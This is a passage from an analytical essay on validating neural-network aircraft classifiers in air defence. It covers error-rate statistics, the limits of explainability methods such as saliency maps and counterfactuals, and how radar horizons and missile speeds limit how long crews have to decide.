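If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. If the true error rate is q, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) when q is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives nq = −ln(0.05), or about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley described in 1983, to surgeons who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

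To support a claim that the error rate is below one in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials without an error. If a single error occurs, they need about 474,000 trials. Live firings cannot provide that many. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, recorded four developmental Patriot flight tests in the 2013 fiscal year.

Testers could collect trials for false alarms much faster from scheduled flights near a working airport. With 800 flights a day, they would have 300,000 in just over a year. But many would be the same flights on the same routes, and a network might classify each one the same way every day. In the extreme case, 1,000 different flights repeated 300 times each would amount to only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 0.3% instead of 0.001%.

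The trials also have to match the conditions in which the system will operate. If only 30 of the 300,000 flights left late and turned sharply to avoid a storm, the network could identify all 30 correctly and still have an error rate of about 10% on such flights. None of the flights would have faced wartime jamming. If developers retrain the network, the old result no longer strictly applies, because the new version may make different errors.

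The upper bound is also a poor number to use in a firing decision. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious figures can have the opposite of their intended effect in later calculations. Suppose a classifier has had no false alarms in 3,000 trials. The upper bound is then 0.1%, which with the 2003 traffic again gives an 18% chance that an alarm is real, and a crew with a 49% threshold would hold fire. If the real false-alarm rate is 0.01%, the correct figure is 68%, and the crew could be killed because they held fire.

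Winkler and colleagues recommend Bayesian estimates that use everything already known about the system, and point out that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. After those 3,000 clean trials, two standard assumptions would give average false-alarm rates of 0.033% and 0.017%. With the 2003 traffic, about 40% of alarms would be real under the first and 57% under the second. The crew would therefore hold fire under the first and shoot under the second, and the test results cannot show which assumption is right.

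### Simulated flights

Simulation can help make up for the shortage of trials. A computer can quickly generate 300,000 flights, including some with storms, broken transponders and jamming that testers could not safely arrange with real airliners. Testers can also connect real air-defence equipment to a simulator and present a crew with more attackers and friendly aircraft than they could fly at any test range.

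When a classifier is tested on simulated flights, a clean result shows only that errors are rare in those flights. Suppose one real flight in 1,000 involves a condition that the programmers left out, and the classifier mislabels 10% of those flights. The overall false-alarm rate is then at least one in 10,000, ten times the limit, even if the classifier makes no errors in a billion simulated flights. Bi and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between simulated and measured range profiles, which is a reason to take the gap between simulation and reality seriously.

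Simulation is much better at finding errors than at proving that they are rare. If a simulated airliner sets off an alarm when it turns at a certain angle, testers can fly a real aircraft along the same path and see whether the alarm recurs. They can also check whether the simulator reproduces flights they have already recorded, although this would not reveal every condition missing from the simulator.

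A fault found in testing may still go unfixed. The Defense Science Board reported that IFF performed very poorly in the 2003 war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the problem permanently. According to an Army document quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), exercises and tests in the region had shown that crews positively identified too few aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said tests had revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s.

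## Why developers often cannot explain an error

After a neural network mislabels an airliner, its developers can usually repeat the mistake. With the recorded input and the right version of the software, they can rerun the calculation, get the same wrong label and read every intermediate number. Suppose the network that gave the late airliner a score of 0.91 for "fighter" was as small as the one Bhutia and colleagues tested. One classification would then take 99 × 99 + 99 × 99 + 99 × 8 = 20,394 multiplications. An investigator who spent ten seconds on each would finish in about 57 hours and get 0.91, but still not know why the network had mistaken an airliner for a fighter. A printout of every weight and intermediate result fully records the calculation, but Sheh and Monteath point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2018) that it is of no practical use except for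 trivial problems.

The developers lack an explanation that is true of the network, short enough for a person to check, and general enough to predict which other aircraft it will mislabel. For the late airliner, it might be that the network labels aircraft as fighters when they are below 3,000 metres and turning faster than two degrees a second. Developers could test this by simulating 1,000 airliners that meet both conditions and 1,000 that don't. If the network labels 900 of the first group as fighters and five of the second, they know which flights are in danger and which training examples to collect. If it mislabels 40 in each group, the explanation is wrong.

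Developers can sometimes find such a reason without reading any weights. Shaya discovered how heavily networks relied on the background of radar images by blanking out the vehicles. ARI gives an example from Project Maven, the American military's image-recognition programme. Maven's training images at first showed only the Middle East, and it was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine. Adding satellite images of Ukraine to the training data fixed this, and nobody had to know what had gone wrong inside the network on any single image.

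These experiments depend on someone guessing the right condition to test. Bhutia and colleagues' network received nine measured quantities. If developers divided each into only ten ranges, they would have a billion combinations to test, and the cause might be a pattern over time that none of those combinations captures.

### Why the weights do not contain a readable reason

A network rarely has a separate unit for each concept. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues examined a network that classifies photographs and found a unit that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They also found that the network combined detectors for parts such as windows and wheels into a car detector, then spread the result over several units that mainly detected dogs.

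A similar mixture in an aircraft classifier would make it hard to trace the late airliner's misidentification to one unit. Switching off any one unit might lower the airliner's fighter score only from 0.91 to 0.90, because dozens of others carry parts of the same pattern. Switching off fifty at once might lower it to 0.2, but would probably also change the labels of many real fighters.

The investigator also has no written criteria to compare the calculation with. When Patriot's point system gave a wrong label, the software had either departed from its criteria, which is a defect, or followed bad criteria. Investigators have traced faults in Patriot and on the American cruiser USS Gettysburg to causes of this kind. A trained network's only specification is its labelled examples, and the late airliner was not among them. Every multiplication was correct, so the software contains no defect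 in the ordinary sense.

Older software can also be hard to explain. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), the philosophers Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because they are too large for anyone to work through, from systems that are opaque in principle. A large body of written rules can be opaque in practice, but Wood and Rebera hold that nearly all networks trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Their claim that these networks are opaque in principle is stronger than the evidence, since Olah and colleagues interpreted parts of a large network. Nobody has shown how much of a network people could eventually understand.

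### Missing records and replaced models

An error in a well-understood network can still go unexplained if the input data are missing. To repeat the calculation, an investigator needs the sensor data exactly as the network received them. A log of only the time, the label and the score is not enough. The data can be small enough to store. A radar that recorded 100 range profiles a second, each with 1,000 four-byte numbers, would produce about 35 gigabytes a day, which fits on an ordinary memory card. But someone has to decide beforehand to keep the data, and an enemy strike can destroy the recordings along with the battery.

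Secrecy also makes errors harder to explain. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, note that much about the design of military systems may be classified or only partly public, so outside researchers must make educated guesses. A manufacturer may also treat its code, weights and training data as trade secrets, so the armed force that fired the missile might depend on the manufacturer to investigate its own product.

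Developers may also have replaced the network by the time anyone examines it. Wood and Rebera point out that if developers retrain a system every few weeks or months, it may be obsolete before reviewers finish examining it. An armed force can partly prevent this problem by archiving each version with its training data, but whoever explains the old version's error must still check whether the new version makes it too.

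### Saliency maps

The most common explanation method for images is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much a slight change in each input number would affect the score, and highlights the numbers with the largest effect. For a range profile, it would highlight some of the 80 or so slices that the airliner fills.

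A related method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* that LIME ignores correlations between the values in the input when it makes these copies. It might therefore test the network on an airliner cruising at 11,000 metres and 20 metres a second, which is too slow to stay in the air. To address this, Lu and colleagues added a neural network to the copying step. They applied their version to software that allocates a radar's time, so their work does not show how well it would explain a classifier.

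Saliency maps can show only which inputs were influential, which Sheh and Monteath distinguish from explaining how the network used them. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Two saliency maps of the same photograph of a dog looked nearly identical, although one supposedly showed the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other showed the evidence that it was a transverse flute. An officer who saw the airliner's nose and engines highlighted under the label "fighter" would still not know why the network had misclassified it, because the map for "airliner" might highlight the same parts.

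Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a map reflected what the network had learned, this should have changed it drastically. In another, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels. These networks had nothing meaningful to learn, so their maps should not have picked out the features of the real classes.

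Some methods failed badly, and Adebayo and colleagues likened their maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Many of the tested methods drew a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero for a network that recognised digits no better than by guessing. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), treats the checks as a minimum that any explanation method should meet, and a method that passes them may still be misleading.

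Researchers have since focused on faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects what the network really does. The usual test removes the inputs that the map ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) summarises the results. Sara Hooker and colleagues removed the highlighted parts, retrained the networks and found that several methods did little better than a random ranking. Later work found that the removal itself can distort the test. If a program replaces part of a picture with a plain grey patch, the patch itself may affect the score. Setting ten slices of a range profile to zero would have the same drawback, since no real aircraft produces such an echo.

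Different tests can also favour different explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when a program removes the marked inputs, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the program keeps only those inputs, and a small fall is good. In the following invented example, two maps explain the same label of "fighter".

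| Fighter score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole profile | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Without the marked slices | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| With only the marked slices | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Map A scores better on comprehensiveness, with a fall of 0.61 against 0.21 for map B, but map B scores better on sufficiency, with a fall of 0.03 against 0.51 for map A. Both maps can be accurate. The slices in map B are enough to produce the label, but other slices contain much the same information. The slices in map A are needed, but they produce the label only together with the rest. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that when measures conflict like this, the choice of measure partly decides which explanation developers and auditors will consider more faithful. A manufacturer could therefore choose the measure that favours its product.

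An inquiry into a wrong shot would also ask why the network chose "fighter" over "airliner". According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), existing measures mostly test explanations of a single label and neglect such comparisons. *PhaseWin* (2026) tested how well maps could find evidence for the correct class in photographs that a network had mislabelled. Every method scored lower than when it explained the wrong label, because the network had responded only weakly to the correct class. This is discouraging for accident investigators, who have to explain such mislabelled cases.

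Some successes also appear to have been partly luck. *Feature salience* (2026) found that the maps highlight visually prominent structures, whether or not they are useful for the task. A map of a brain scan may therefore look right because the lesion stands out anyway. A map of a range profile would likewise highlight the strongest peaks, even if the network based its label on the weak echoes between them.

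Researchers who work with satellite and aerial images have seldom evaluated their explanations with numerical measures. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) cites a review of about 200 publications on explainable AI in that field, of which only 16 did so. The rest mostly relied on looking at the maps, which Adebayo and colleagues had shown to be unreliable. Even numerical measures cannot compare an explanation with the true one, because nobody knows what that is.

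A saliency map is most useful to someone who already suspects what is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues found in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) that explanations were poor at revealing shortcuts the user did not know to look for.

### Counterfactuals and concepts

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the label. For the late airliner, it might be that the network would have chosen "airliner" if the turn rate had been 1.5 degrees a second instead of 2.5. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), mainly to help people understand and contest automated decisions about them, such as a refused loan.

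Anyone with access to the network can check a counterfactual by running the network on the altered input. But many changes would alter the label, such as the airliner turning more slowly, flying 800 metres higher or returning a stronger echo. Tiny changes to all 99 inputs, in a combination that no aircraft would produce, might also alter it. A search program usually picks the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how the program's developers weigh a degree per second of turn against a hundred metres of height.

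A counterfactual is a good starting point for an accident investigator because it suggests a condition to test. If slowing the turn corrects the label for this flight, developers can try the same change on 1,000 other mislabelled flights. If it corrects 950 of them, they have probably found the cause or something close to it. If it corrects only 30, they have learned little about the errors on flights other than this one.

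Concept-based methods start from ideas that people already have. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), Been Kim and colleagues collected pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and compared the network's internal numbers for these with its numbers for random pictures. The difference gives a direction inside the network that corresponds to stripes. They then calculated the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's zebra score.

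To test the method, the researchers trained networks on pictures with written captions, varying how often the captions were right. This let them know whether each network relied on the picture or the caption, and the method's results matched this. When they instead showed people saliency maps of the same networks, people correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

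Developers could use this method to test whether a radar classifier's "fighter" label depends on the pattern from spinning engine blades. They would need recordings with and without that pattern, and the answer depends on which recordings they choose. Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), found that changing the example dataset could greatly change the explanation of the same network. The method can also test only concepts that someone has thought of. If the classifier had learned to recognise a noisy receiver, for example, testing only for aircraft parts would not reveal this.

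### Internal circuits

Some researchers try to work out how a network calculates its output by finding the features it computes and tracing how they combine. Because single units mix several features, researchers often train a second network to separate the mixture into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

The best-known recent results come from language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas that led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced those features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a much stronger test than judging whether a map looks sensible, because the researchers correctly predicted the effect of changing a part. But they obtained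 satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and considered even their successes incomplete.

Researchers have applied similar tools to networks that process photographs, and the mathematics would also allow their use on radar. The hard part would be naming the features. In a language model, a researcher can read the sentences that activate a feature and notice that they all concern Texas. In a range-profile classifier, the examples would be rows of peaks, and the researcher would have to link each pattern to a part of an aircraft at a known angle. None of the radar studies described here traced circuits in this way. An armed force might have done so in secret, but the results from language models are not yet evidence that developers could explain an error in an air-defence classifier.

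### Classifiers built to be interpretable

Developers can also build a classifier whose final steps a person can follow. Wang and colleagues, who labelled airliners in satellite radar images, illustrate the aim with a sum: 0.35 × red colour + 0.40 × round shape + 0.25 × small size = apple. Each number is how much that quality counts as evidence that the object is an apple.

For radar, they replaced colour and shape with simple reflectors. One is the dihedral, two flat surfaces at a right angle, roughly like an airliner's fin and tailplane. The others are a three-sided corner, a cylinder and a sphere. A program can tell them apart partly by their length and partly by how the echo changes with the radar's frequency. In the formula Wang and colleagues use, the echo's strength is proportional to $f^{\alpha}$, where f is the frequency. For a dihedral, α is 1, so doubling the frequency doubles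 the echo's strength. For a sphere, α is 0, so the strength stays the same.

A program first fits such reflectors to each training image and groups them, usually into six components. Wang and colleagues sometimes grouped them by physical type and sometimes only by similarity, in which case a component may not have a simple name. A neural network then learns internal features that a further calculation can split into approximate versions of these components. Finally, a single layer multiplies each approximate component by a weight and adds the results to give a score for each class.

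To test the split, Wang and colleagues recombined the components and measured how far the result differed from the original features. On images of military vehicles, the error stayed below 0.015 for the first part of the split and was negligible for the second. They also showed that the classifier weighted the components differently for different vehicles. For airliners, they showed pictures of the components but did not report these errors.

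A low error means the split loses little of what the network computed. It is weaker evidence that a piece labelled "dihedral" corresponds to a real dihedral on the target, because a deep network still computes the features before the split produces a readable sum, and that computation remains hard to interpret.

The results for ships include an error that the method should have helped to explain. Wang and colleagues trained the network on six types of ship with 11 different amounts of training data. In nine of the 11 tests, it labelled none of the general cargo ships correctly. These nine included the test with the most data, in which it labelled 85% of all ships correctly. The dataset has another class called "cargo", and the network may have confused the two. Wang and colleagues did not use the components to find out, or test whether the components helped people predict the network's errors.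 The method makes the last step of a decision visible, but no one has yet shown that it can explain a mistake.

Making the classifier readable did not appear to reduce its accuracy, which was 85%, compared with 57% for the best of 17 other methods on the same six ship types. A gap that large needs independent confirmation, but it is evidence against the assumption that a readable classifier must perform worse.

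*MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026) proposes splitting each range profile into a mask, features and noise. It describes this as the first decomposition to make the classification of these profiles explainable, and as a way to train a classifier that noise does not bias. This could prevent a network from recognising a class by its noise when developers had recorded that class with a noisier radar. If such a classifier still misidentified an airliner as a fighter, its developers could rule out noise as the cause, but would still have to find out what in the aircraft's echo had caused the error.

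### Whether explanations improve decisions

An operator about to fire needs a different explanation from an accident investigator. The operator has seconds to judge whether one label is right, while the investigator may have months and has to find the true cause and the other aircraft at risk. Sheh and Monteath argue that a plausible explanation may be good enough for an ordinary user, but accident investigators need one that comes from the process that produced the decision, and they need to know how the training data led to that process. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, they write, the people in charge will want to know how the training data led to the error, because that may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake.

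According to Sheh and Monteath, most methods in 2018 constructed an explanation after the decision. They warn that users may be unable to tell such an explanation from a true one. Any number of explanations can fit one decision, just as any number of curves can pass through one point. A false but plausible explanation is worse for an operator than none if it makes a wrong label more convincing.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a four-year programme on explainable AI in 2017. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that the effect on performance was less consistent. Explanations helped only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make users do worse. They were most helpful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. In air defence, an airliner running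 late would be such a case.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and their answers were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's confidence score.

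In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of flats with the help of a simple model. People who could see how it worked were better at predicting its answers but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. These tasks had little in common with air defence, where a deadline of a few seconds would probably make an explanation even harder to use, but operators with months of training might learn to use one well.

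### The dispute over requiring explanations

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees the laws of war, called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. ARI wants manufacturers to meet standards that include explainability before they can win an American military contract. They would also have to document the system's training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. The argument for such demands is strongest for errors that recur. If developers cannot find the reason for one wrong label, they cannot be sure they have fixed the problem, and every battery with the same software could make the same error.

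Wood accepts that explanations help designers and the people who investigate faults, but argues that they are of little use during firing. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read them. An explanation prepared in advance would have to list every angle, temperature and type of weather that might affect the decision, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. If a person does supervise the weapon, a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the error, and a full one takes too long to read. He also fears that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and put people who don't know the system well in charge of it.

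He would rather rely on people who have trained with one system for a long time, and compares them to dog handlers. Wood can distinguish six ways his dog Buddy sniffs, and so can predict what the dog will do next, but he could not teach this skill in writing. The comparison rightly shows that people can predict something they cannot explain, but it fits an air-defence classifier less well, because a handler sees a dog's mistakes every day, while a crew may never see its classifier identify a real enemy aircraft. The crew's experience may also no longer apply if the developers retrain the network.

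Wood's main historical example also supports his opponents in part. He attributes the loss of Iran Air 655 to poor teamwork between people and machines, not to a lack of understanding of Aegis's processes. But the identification supervisor did not realise that his control unit was still receiving signals from the airfield at Bandar Abbas. A short message explaining where the replying aircraft was might have prevented the false report of an F-14. The supervisor could have read it in a second during the engagement, and it would have been easy to provide because the unit followed written rules.

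Wood also assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will set their systems to avoid false alarms, even if they then miss more real targets. That is reasonable for a weapon that targets vehicles, but a ship's captain who expects a missile has a strong reason to choose the opposite setting.

Wood and Rebera propose human judgement as a remedy for opacity. By default, they write, a commander should not use an opaque system, but she may if she would otherwise be so overloaded that her own decisions would become unreliable. In one of their examples, security software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and an operator checks the video and sees no weapon. The remedy works there because anyone can understand the video, but an operator with only a range profile has no such picture to check. In another example, the commander lets an opaque system handle the whole engagement, but only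 against incoming missiles and drones. That limit would not protect the late airliner if the same system had labelled it a missile.

Defenders of opaque systems often reply that people are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers. Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. The inquiry could question the petty officer who reported that Iran Air 655 was descending, but it could not establish why he had said so.

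People, however, can be asked for reasons and held to them. Before a shot, a captain can ask an officer why he thinks an aircraft is hostile. If the officer says that it is descending, someone else can check its height. His reason may not be what caused his belief, but it is a claim about the aircraft that others can check in time. Afterwards, his superiors can hold him to the rule he gave, and he can change what he does next time. A saliency map only shows which slices of the echo mattered, and nobody on the ship can check whether those slices are a good reason to fire.

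Human review adds an explanation only if someone asks for reasons. A crew that approves every label within three seconds gives no more reasons than the network does. Without explaining the network, software can display information that the operator can check, such as whether the track is climbing, whether its civil code matches a scheduled flight, or whether its viewing angle was rare in the training data. This would be more useful to the operator than a heat map.

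Demands for explanations in accident inquiries and contracts would be easier to enforce if they came with a test. An armed force could give a manufacturer 50 errors to explain, then require it to predict which of 1,000 new flights the network would mislabel. A manufacturer whose explanations were true and general would do much better than chance. Making false explanations convincing would not improve its predictions.

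## How many seconds a defender has

An operator can check a label against a height readout or a flight list only if that leaves time to fire. The heights and speeds of the radar, the target and the interceptor set an upper limit on the time available.

### From the horizon to the last possible launch

Radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a radar can't normally detect an object below its horizon. For a radar at height h above a smooth Earth of radius R, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance d to the horizon as (R + h)² = R² + d². Because h is tiny compared with R, d is close to √(2Rh). Air bends radio waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using four thirds of the Earth's real radius, or about 8,500 km. With h in metres and d in kilometres, d is then 4.12√h. The target has a horizon of its own, and the two distances add up:

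$$d = 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the sea and an anti-ship missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The radar can first detect the missile at 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 28 km. A more powerful radar at the same height would not detect it any farther away, although a duct like the one near the Vincennes might extend the range.

The ship's interceptor averages 900 m/s and must meet the missile at least 5 km away. If r is that distance, v the missile's speed and u the interceptor's, the crew has to launch within

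$$t = \frac{d-r}{v}-\frac{r}{u}$$

A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 75.5 seconds to get from the horizon to the 5 km mark. The interceptor needs 5.6 seconds to reach that mark, so the defender must launch it within about 70 seconds of the missile appearing. If the missile flies at 900 m/s, the defender has about 20 seconds.

The equipment uses up part of this time. If the antenna turns once every two seconds, it may take two seconds to detect the missile and four more, or two further turns, to confirm the track. Classification and the data link might take one second each and the launcher two, for a total of ten seconds. That leaves a person 60 seconds to judge the slower missile and ten to judge the faster one. Whitely's *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (2001) calls reaction time the critical factor in defending a ship against the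 most advanced missiles. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, which describes the U.S. Navy's equipment for ships without Aegis, gives less than a minute between detection and engagement for real anti-ship missiles.

A worked example in Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* allows only ten seconds for the whole reaction, from detection to launch. With the equipment times above, a person would have about two of those seconds. The example also shows how a fast missile leaves no time for a second shot after a miss. A radar detects the missile at 56 km, and the interceptor flies at the speed of sound. If the missile flies at the same speed, the two meet 26 km out, and after a miss the crew has more than a minute before the missile arrives. If the missile is three times as fast, they meet at 11.3 km, and after a miss it arrives 11 seconds later. To make two attempts against the faster missile,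 the crew would have to launch the second interceptor before knowing whether the first had hit.

An operator can read a label and a height in ten seconds, but probably can't telephone an airport. A classifier that settled on "airliner" as slowly as Bhutia and colleagues' did could use up all ten seconds. Sixty seconds allows more checks but doesn't guarantee a good decision. The captain of the Vincennes had nearly four minutes and still shot down an airliner. The crew may also have been idle for hours. Hawley quotes an American general who asked how to keep Patriot crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

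### Why an airliner seems urgent

An airliner at a height of 10 km comes over the same ship's horizon at 4.12 × (4.47 + 100), or about 430 km. At 250 m/s it needs nearly 29 minutes to reach the ship. Few crews would have that long, because the radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. Boord and Hoffman point out that a radar needs 16 times the power to double its range. Even if the radar first detected the airliner at 100 km, the crew would have more than six minutes.

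The time pressure therefore depends on what the crew thinks the airliner is. The operator near Tehran reportedly had only ten seconds because he took the airliner for a cruise missile, but waiting would have harmed nobody. Misidentifying an aircraft makes it a target and also shortens the time in which anyone can correct the mistake.

Software could reduce this second effect by calculating the deadline from the track's measured distance and speed and displaying it next to the label. For a track 20 km away that is approaching at 250 m/s, the display would show 54 seconds, even if the label "missile" made the operator feel that he had to fire at once. This works less well when the crew suspects an attacking aircraft, because the aircraft might release a much faster missile. The deadline then depends on the maximum range of weapons that the aircraft may not be carrying. Whitely imagines a battle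 in which an aircraft leaves dense airline traffic and fires two missiles at a group of ships.

Crews sometimes detect an airliner late. Suppose the delayed flight from behind the ridge comes into view 30 km from the battery, flying towards it at 130 m/s. The formula gives the crew about three minutes, much less than for an airliner at cruising height but far more than for a supersonic missile. The crew of a short-range launcher that relies on a radar with a range of 25 km would have only 100 seconds from detecting an airliner at 250 m/s until it passed overhead.

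A crew may also have switched its radar off to hide from missiles that home in on radar signals. When the crew switches it on again, every aircraft in range appears as a new track, including an airliner that may be only 10 km away. The crew has not seen the airliner climb from a runway or follow a corridor, which would have made the flight look ordinary. A neighbouring battery that had kept its radar on could supply the airliner's earlier track.

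### Typical times for missiles and drones

The following table is based on the same radar and interceptor, and the last column subtracts ten seconds for the equipment. The drone speeds are roughly those reported for Iran's propeller-driven and jet-powered Shahed drones. For ballistic missiles, the interception takes place 20 km away, and the speeds are simple estimates that ignore air resistance. Air resistance slows real missiles, so the true times would be somewhat longer.

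| Object | Speed | Distance at detection | Time left for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone at 100 m | 50 m/s | 60 km, the horizon | 18 minutes |
| The same drone with a weak echo | 50 m/s | 15 km | 3 minutes |
| Jet-powered drone at 100 m | 150 m/s | 60 km, the horizon | 6 minutes |
| The same drone with a weak echo | 150 m/s | 15 km | 51 seconds |
| Subsonic anti-ship missile | 300 m/s | 28 km, the horizon | 60 seconds |
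| Supersonic anti-ship missile | 900 m/s | 28 km, the horizon | 10 seconds |
| Ballistic missile with a 300 km range | 1,700 m/s | 100 km | 15 seconds |
| Ballistic missile with a 1,000 km range | 3,100 m/s | 100 km | None |
| Airliner at 10 km | 250 m/s | 430 km, the horizon | 28 minutes |

A person usually has time to approve a shot at a single slow drone, as someone did in the Intelic test. The time available depends mostly on how far away the drone is detected. That distance can be short because small drones reflect little radar energy and can fly low among ground echoes.

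American forces had no time to respond when a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, in January 2024. The military's initial assessment found that the radar had probably missed the drone, perhaps because it flew low, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*. Officials had earlier suggested that the defenders mistook it for a returning American drone. The base had electronic equipment for disabling or diverting drones but no weapon that could shoot one down, so a longer warning would mainly have helped people take cover.

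The drone that killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026 also arrived without an alarm. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that the soldiers had left their bunkers after an all-clear about 20 minutes earlier. KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* reports that survivors described an unfamiliar sound lasting about ten seconds. At 150 m/s, a drone covers 1.5 km in ten seconds.

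*Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (Anews, 2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the drone was jet-powered and dived vertically. If it had approached at a height of 2,000 metres, it would have been above the horizon of a 20-metre-high radar for more than 20 minutes. It may instead have flown low and climbed just before the dive. The Army blacked out more than 50 pages of its report, and it remains unclear why the radar missed the drone. The horizon calculation gives only the longest possible warning, and a crew may get much less.

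### When several threats arrive together

An attacker can use up a crew's time by sending more objects than the crew can judge. If each decision takes ten seconds, two missiles that appear together fill a 20-second window, and the crew can't consider a third in time. If the crew spends ten of those seconds establishing that another track is an airliner, it has time for only one of the two missiles.

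Boord and Hoffman distinguish simultaneous raids from stream raids, in which missiles follow one another along the same path. In a stream, a queue builds up whenever missiles appear faster than the crew can decide about them. Suppose a missile appears every seven seconds, and the crew needs ten seconds to decide about each one and must finish within 20 seconds of its appearance. The crew finishes with the fourth missile 40 seconds after the first appears, one second before the deadline, and with the fifth after 50 seconds, two seconds too late. An attacker can lengthen the queue cheaply with a jammer that sends back delayed copies of the radar's pulses, which appear as more missiles behind the real one.

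Recent attacks have been large enough to make this a practical problem. Ukraine's air force counted more than 800 drones and decoys and 13 missiles in a single Russian attack on the night of 6–7 September 2025. If they had been spread evenly over ten hours, one would have come every 44 seconds across the country. In the Iran war, General Caine's figures for the first four days average out to one missile or drone every 138 seconds across several countries. The U.S. Army's inquiry into the Kuwait strike called the campaign "the most intense sustained aerial attack since World War II", according to KJLH.

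If objects arrived at these average rates, a crew that took ten seconds over each one could keep up. But an attacker can send them in waves and concentrate them on a few targets. The crew's workload depends on how many reach its sector in the same minute, which the national totals do not show.

### Ways to gain time

Raising the radar gives the crew more time against low-flying missiles. If the radar in the example were raised from 20 metres to 80, it would detect the missile at 46 km, and the time to the last launch against the faster missile would increase from 20 seconds to 40. A ship can't carry a heavy radar that high, and a hilltop radar is easier for an enemy to find.

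For a radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres, the horizon for the same missile is 400 km away. Even if the radar could detect such a small object against the sea at only half that distance, the last chance to launch an interceptor would come three and a half minutes after detection. This assumes that the interceptor can use the aircraft's data, since the ship's own radar still can't detect the missile until it is 28 km away. If the interceptor can't use that data, the extra minutes help with identification but don't allow an earlier shot. An airborne radar could also have followed the late airliner from the runway, because the ridge would not have blocked the radar's view. Keeping such aircraft in the air day and night is expensive, and the enemy will try to shoot them down.

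Sharing tracks has a similar effect at lower cost if another unit is in the right place. A second ship 20 km closer to the attacker would detect the 900 m/s missile 22 seconds earlier. Whitely describes a network that combines several ships' radar measurements into one track. This can also overcome poor radar conditions around a single ship, but all the ships then share any mistake in the combined track.

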